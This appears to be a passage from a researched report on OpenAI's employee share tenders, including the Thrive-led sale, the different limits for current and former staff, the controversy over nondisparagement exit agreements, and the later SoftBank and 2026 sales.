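Neither OpenAI nor Thrive has published the amount sold, the number of sellers or a full list of buyers. A later total allows a rough estimate. The Information's *OpenAI Employees Have Cashed Out $3 Billion in Shares* (2025) put all sales by current and former employees since 2021 at nearly $3 billion. SoftBank's purchases in early 2025 accounted for $1.74 billion of that, and the spring 2023 tender for just over $300 million:

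$3 billion − $1.74 billion − $0.3 billion ≈ $0.96 billion

The remainder has to cover both the 2021 tender and the one Thrive led. The spring 2023 tender and SoftBank's main purchase were each about 1% of the company. If the 2021 sale was also about 1%, it raised about $140 million, which leaves roughly $800 million for Thrive's tender.

This estimate is loose because The Information rounded its total, which may include smaller sales, and because investors could have sold in the tender alongside employees. Still, it makes employee sales far above $1 billion unlikely and suggests that Stern's $500 million figure was below the final amount.

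### Different terms for people who had left

OpenAI treated sellers differently depending on where they worked. Current employees sold first, and in at least two tenders each employee could sell up to $10 million. Former employees sold later, with a limit of $2 million. People who had joined a competitor could not take part in the tender and instead sold directly to OpenAI or to investors it had approved in advance.

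CNBC did not say which tenders had the $10 million and $2 million limits. OpenAI had held only three tenders by then, so the limits applied to Thrive's or to both earlier ones. The Information later reported that employees could sell between $2 million and $10 million in each sale, which makes it more likely that the limits applied to Thrive's. The later dates for former employees and the separate route for competitors' staff come from OpenAI's description of its general practice, and CNBC did not link either to Thrive's tender.

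The rules would have greatly affected the illustrative holder whose units were worth $9.6 million at the new price. The table assumes that all the units had vested and that there were enough buyers.

| Holder's position | Could sell | Left unsold |
|---|---|---|
| Current employee | $9.6 million | Nothing |
| Former employee | $2 million | $7.6 million |
| Now at a competitor | Only outside the tender, limit not public | Unknown |
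| Left without signing the exit agreement | Nothing, if OpenAI enforced its terms | $9.6 million |

Resigning shortly before the tender could therefore have cost this person $7.6 million in immediate cash. OpenAI told staff it would try to hold about one tender a year. At an unchanged price, a former employee would have needed five tenders to sell as much as a current employee could sell in one.

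The former employee still owned the unsold units. At the $157 billion valuation of late 2024, the remaining $7.6 million would have grown to about $13.9 million before dilution. But the former employee had no choice about taking the risk of holding units in a company that had nearly collapsed a few months before the sale.

OpenAI held separate sales for current and former employees to avoid delaying current staff, and to learn how much they would sell before it committed to terms for leavers. It excluded competitors' employees to protect the confidential information in its offer documents, which is a plausible concern. None of these reasons explains why a former employee who had not joined a competitor should have been able to sell only a fifth as much as a current one.

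An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that all eligible holders had been able to sell at the same price, "regardless of where they work or what they signed at departure". That statement could be true even if one person could sell $10 million of units and another only $2 million. It also did not define who was eligible.

Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, thought OpenAI was taking a tough position but said that many private companies keep similar discretion over their equity. Larry Albukerk, whose firm helps technology workers sell private stock, was more worried about the effect on current employees, who he told CNBC would ultimately become ex-employees.

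### The exit agreement

Former employees' access to tenders also depended on the exit papers OpenAI asked them to sign. CNBC saw an exit agreement with a warning that holders of vested units who did not sign would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". Those who signed still had to comply with all applicable company policies, "as determined by OpenAI".

Those who signed promised not to criticise the company. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed the terms. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Vox reporter Kelsey Piper, who wrote that the ban on criticism lasted for life and that even admitting the agreement existed would violate it. People who refused to sign risked losing their vested units. According to GadgetBlog's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees*, one person refused anyway, apparently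 giving up equity worth several times their family's net worth.

Altman said he had not known about the threat to vested equity. Vox then published the April 2023 company agreement, which gave OpenAI sweeping powers over that equity. Business Insider noted that the agreement carried Altman's signature. This makes it hard to believe that he knew nothing of those powers, but it does not prove that he knew how staff were using them against departing employees, because the exit papers were separate documents.

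On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", Bloomberg (2024) reported. It also released them from promises not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual, according to Quartz.

The letter did not make clear whether OpenAI could still exclude someone from a tender. An excluded holder would have kept units that paid nothing and that they could not sell without the company's consent. For someone who needed the money, this was not much better than losing the units. One former employee asked OpenAI about this in late May and had received no answer when CNBC published its report in June.

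He also asked whether OpenAI might force former employees to sell their units back. The company had reserved the right to do so at "fair market value", which employees had declared to be $0 at each grant. Some feared that OpenAI could take their units for nothing. The company said it had never required a repurchase at $0.

These powers dated from at least April 2023, so OpenAI held them throughout Thrive's tender. CNBC did not say when the exit agreement it saw came into use, and it named no one OpenAI had excluded from this sale for refusing to sign. If the spokesperson's statement was accurate, OpenAI may never have enforced the clause. The threat could still have led people who believed it to sign and keep quiet.

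### The June 2024 reversal

OpenAI changed its rules in June, about three months after the round ended. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported that current and former employees would have the same sales limit, and that former employees working for competitors could join the tender on the same terms as other former employees. OpenAI also promised not to force anyone to sell at fair market value and said it would revise its documents accordingly.

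Current employees kept one advantage over former employees. If holders wanted to sell more shares than the investors had agreed to buy, current employees would have priority, and OpenAI could reduce the amount former employees could sell. This would matter most when investors were nervous about OpenAI, which is also when former employees might most want to sell.

The new rules did not mention "donation rounds", in which current employees could give some of their vested equity to charity and receive a tax benefit. OpenAI later opened the rounds to former employees, according to FeedBagel's *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change*.

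The reversal came too late for anyone who had left before Thrive's tender and wanted to sell more than the rules allowed. It could help them only with the units they still held.

### Whether the money made people freer to leave

Some chief executives argue that letting employees sell shares helps to retain them, but The Information pointed out that it may also encourage them to leave, start their own companies or retire. One tender can do both at different times. Before Thrive's closed, an employee thinking of resigning had a good reason to wait for the money. Afterwards that reason was gone. OpenAI's reported powers applied to units, not to cash a buyer had already paid, so someone who had sold everything could refuse the exit agreement without losing anything.

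The $10 million limit would have left most of the largest holders with much of their equity unsold. An employee with $30 million in vested units would still have had two-thirds of them after the sale, and would have needed OpenAI's permission to sell the rest. Sutskever's vested units were worth about $4 billion on the figures Lightcap gave during the crisis, so he could have sold only 0.25% of them. Recent hires got no cash, but the sale gave them evidence that they might make money if they stayed long enough.

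The tender therefore probably did most to free people who had been at OpenAI for a few years and held several million dollars in units. It did less for the senior people who knew most about how the company was run, although many of them may already have been rich enough to speak as they liked.

There is little evidence of how people responded. Sutskever and Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, announced their departures in May 2024, two months after the round ended. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". No source connects either departure to the sale, though the timing would fit someone who had waited for it. In Sutskever's case, $10 million is very unlikely to have decided his plans. In early June another employee who had just resigned told colleagues on Slack that the leadership's response to the dispute over exit papers had "completely broken" his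 trust.

Criticism from former employees became more organised the following year. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 twelve of them asked a federal judge to let them submit a brief in Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission. Goldman (2025) reported that nine signed an open letter against the company's planned restructuring. Some may have sold units by then, but OpenAI had also lifted the ban on criticism. The end of the ban explains the criticism more directly, since anyone who had agreed to it would otherwise have been breaking a contract.

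### The later tenders

SoftBank's purchase in late 2024 was the first big test of the new rules. About 400 current and former employees could each sell up to $10 million, according to *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (Goldman, 2024). If holders offered more than SoftBank would buy, OpenAI guaranteed former employees only $2 million in sales, their previous limit. The guarantee was probably not needed, because SoftBank bought $1.5 billion of units and had been willing to buy $1.6 billion.

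Even the founders of the rival company Anthropic who had left OpenAI in 2021 appeared to qualify, although Anthropic would not say whether any of its staff sold shares. Thrive was involved indirectly, having led the October funding round whose price SoftBank matched.

About 74% of eligible holders took part in the SoftBank sale, The Information reported, compared with 90% of eligible current employees in August 2021. Those who sold in 2021 had received $52 a unit, about a quarter of what SoftBank paid, so holding on must have looked more attractive this time.

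Clark (2025) reported in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* that Thrive, SoftBank and Dragoneer Investment Group were among the planned buyers in the next large sale. When it closed in October 2025, holders had sold $6.6 billion of stock at a $500 billion valuation, although OpenAI had authorised up to $10.3 billion. Newsio (2025) cited a person briefed on internal discussions who said the company saw the low take-up as a sign of confidence in its future.

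That reading was convenient for OpenAI, but the sales limit, now $30 million, may also have held down the total. About 75 of roughly 600 sellers reached it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*. Those 75 received about $2.25 billion, a third of the sale, and some would presumably have sold more without the limit. The other sellers averaged a little over $8 million each.

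Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* reported that OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees in August 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. No outside investors took part, so Thrive had no role. OpenAI could afford the purchase because it had raised $122 billion in March, but this time it paid employees with money it could have spent on computing power.

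A stock market listing would give employees another way to sell, and some may prefer to wait for one. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) gives this as a possible reason Anthropic's employees sold less stock earlier that year than investors were ready to buy.

The Next Web reported that Thrive kept investing in OpenAI after the 2024 closing, at valuations of $150 billion and $285 billion. Clark and Mascarenhas, in *Why Josh Kushner Became OpenAI’s Fundraising Sherpa*, wrote that these repeat investments tied Kushner's reputation and his funds' returns more closely to the company. At the August 2026 price, the units Thrive bought from employees at an $86 billion valuation would have been worth almost ten times what it paid, before dilution. Thrive has not disclosed how much of its OpenAI stake it is now selling, or at what price.
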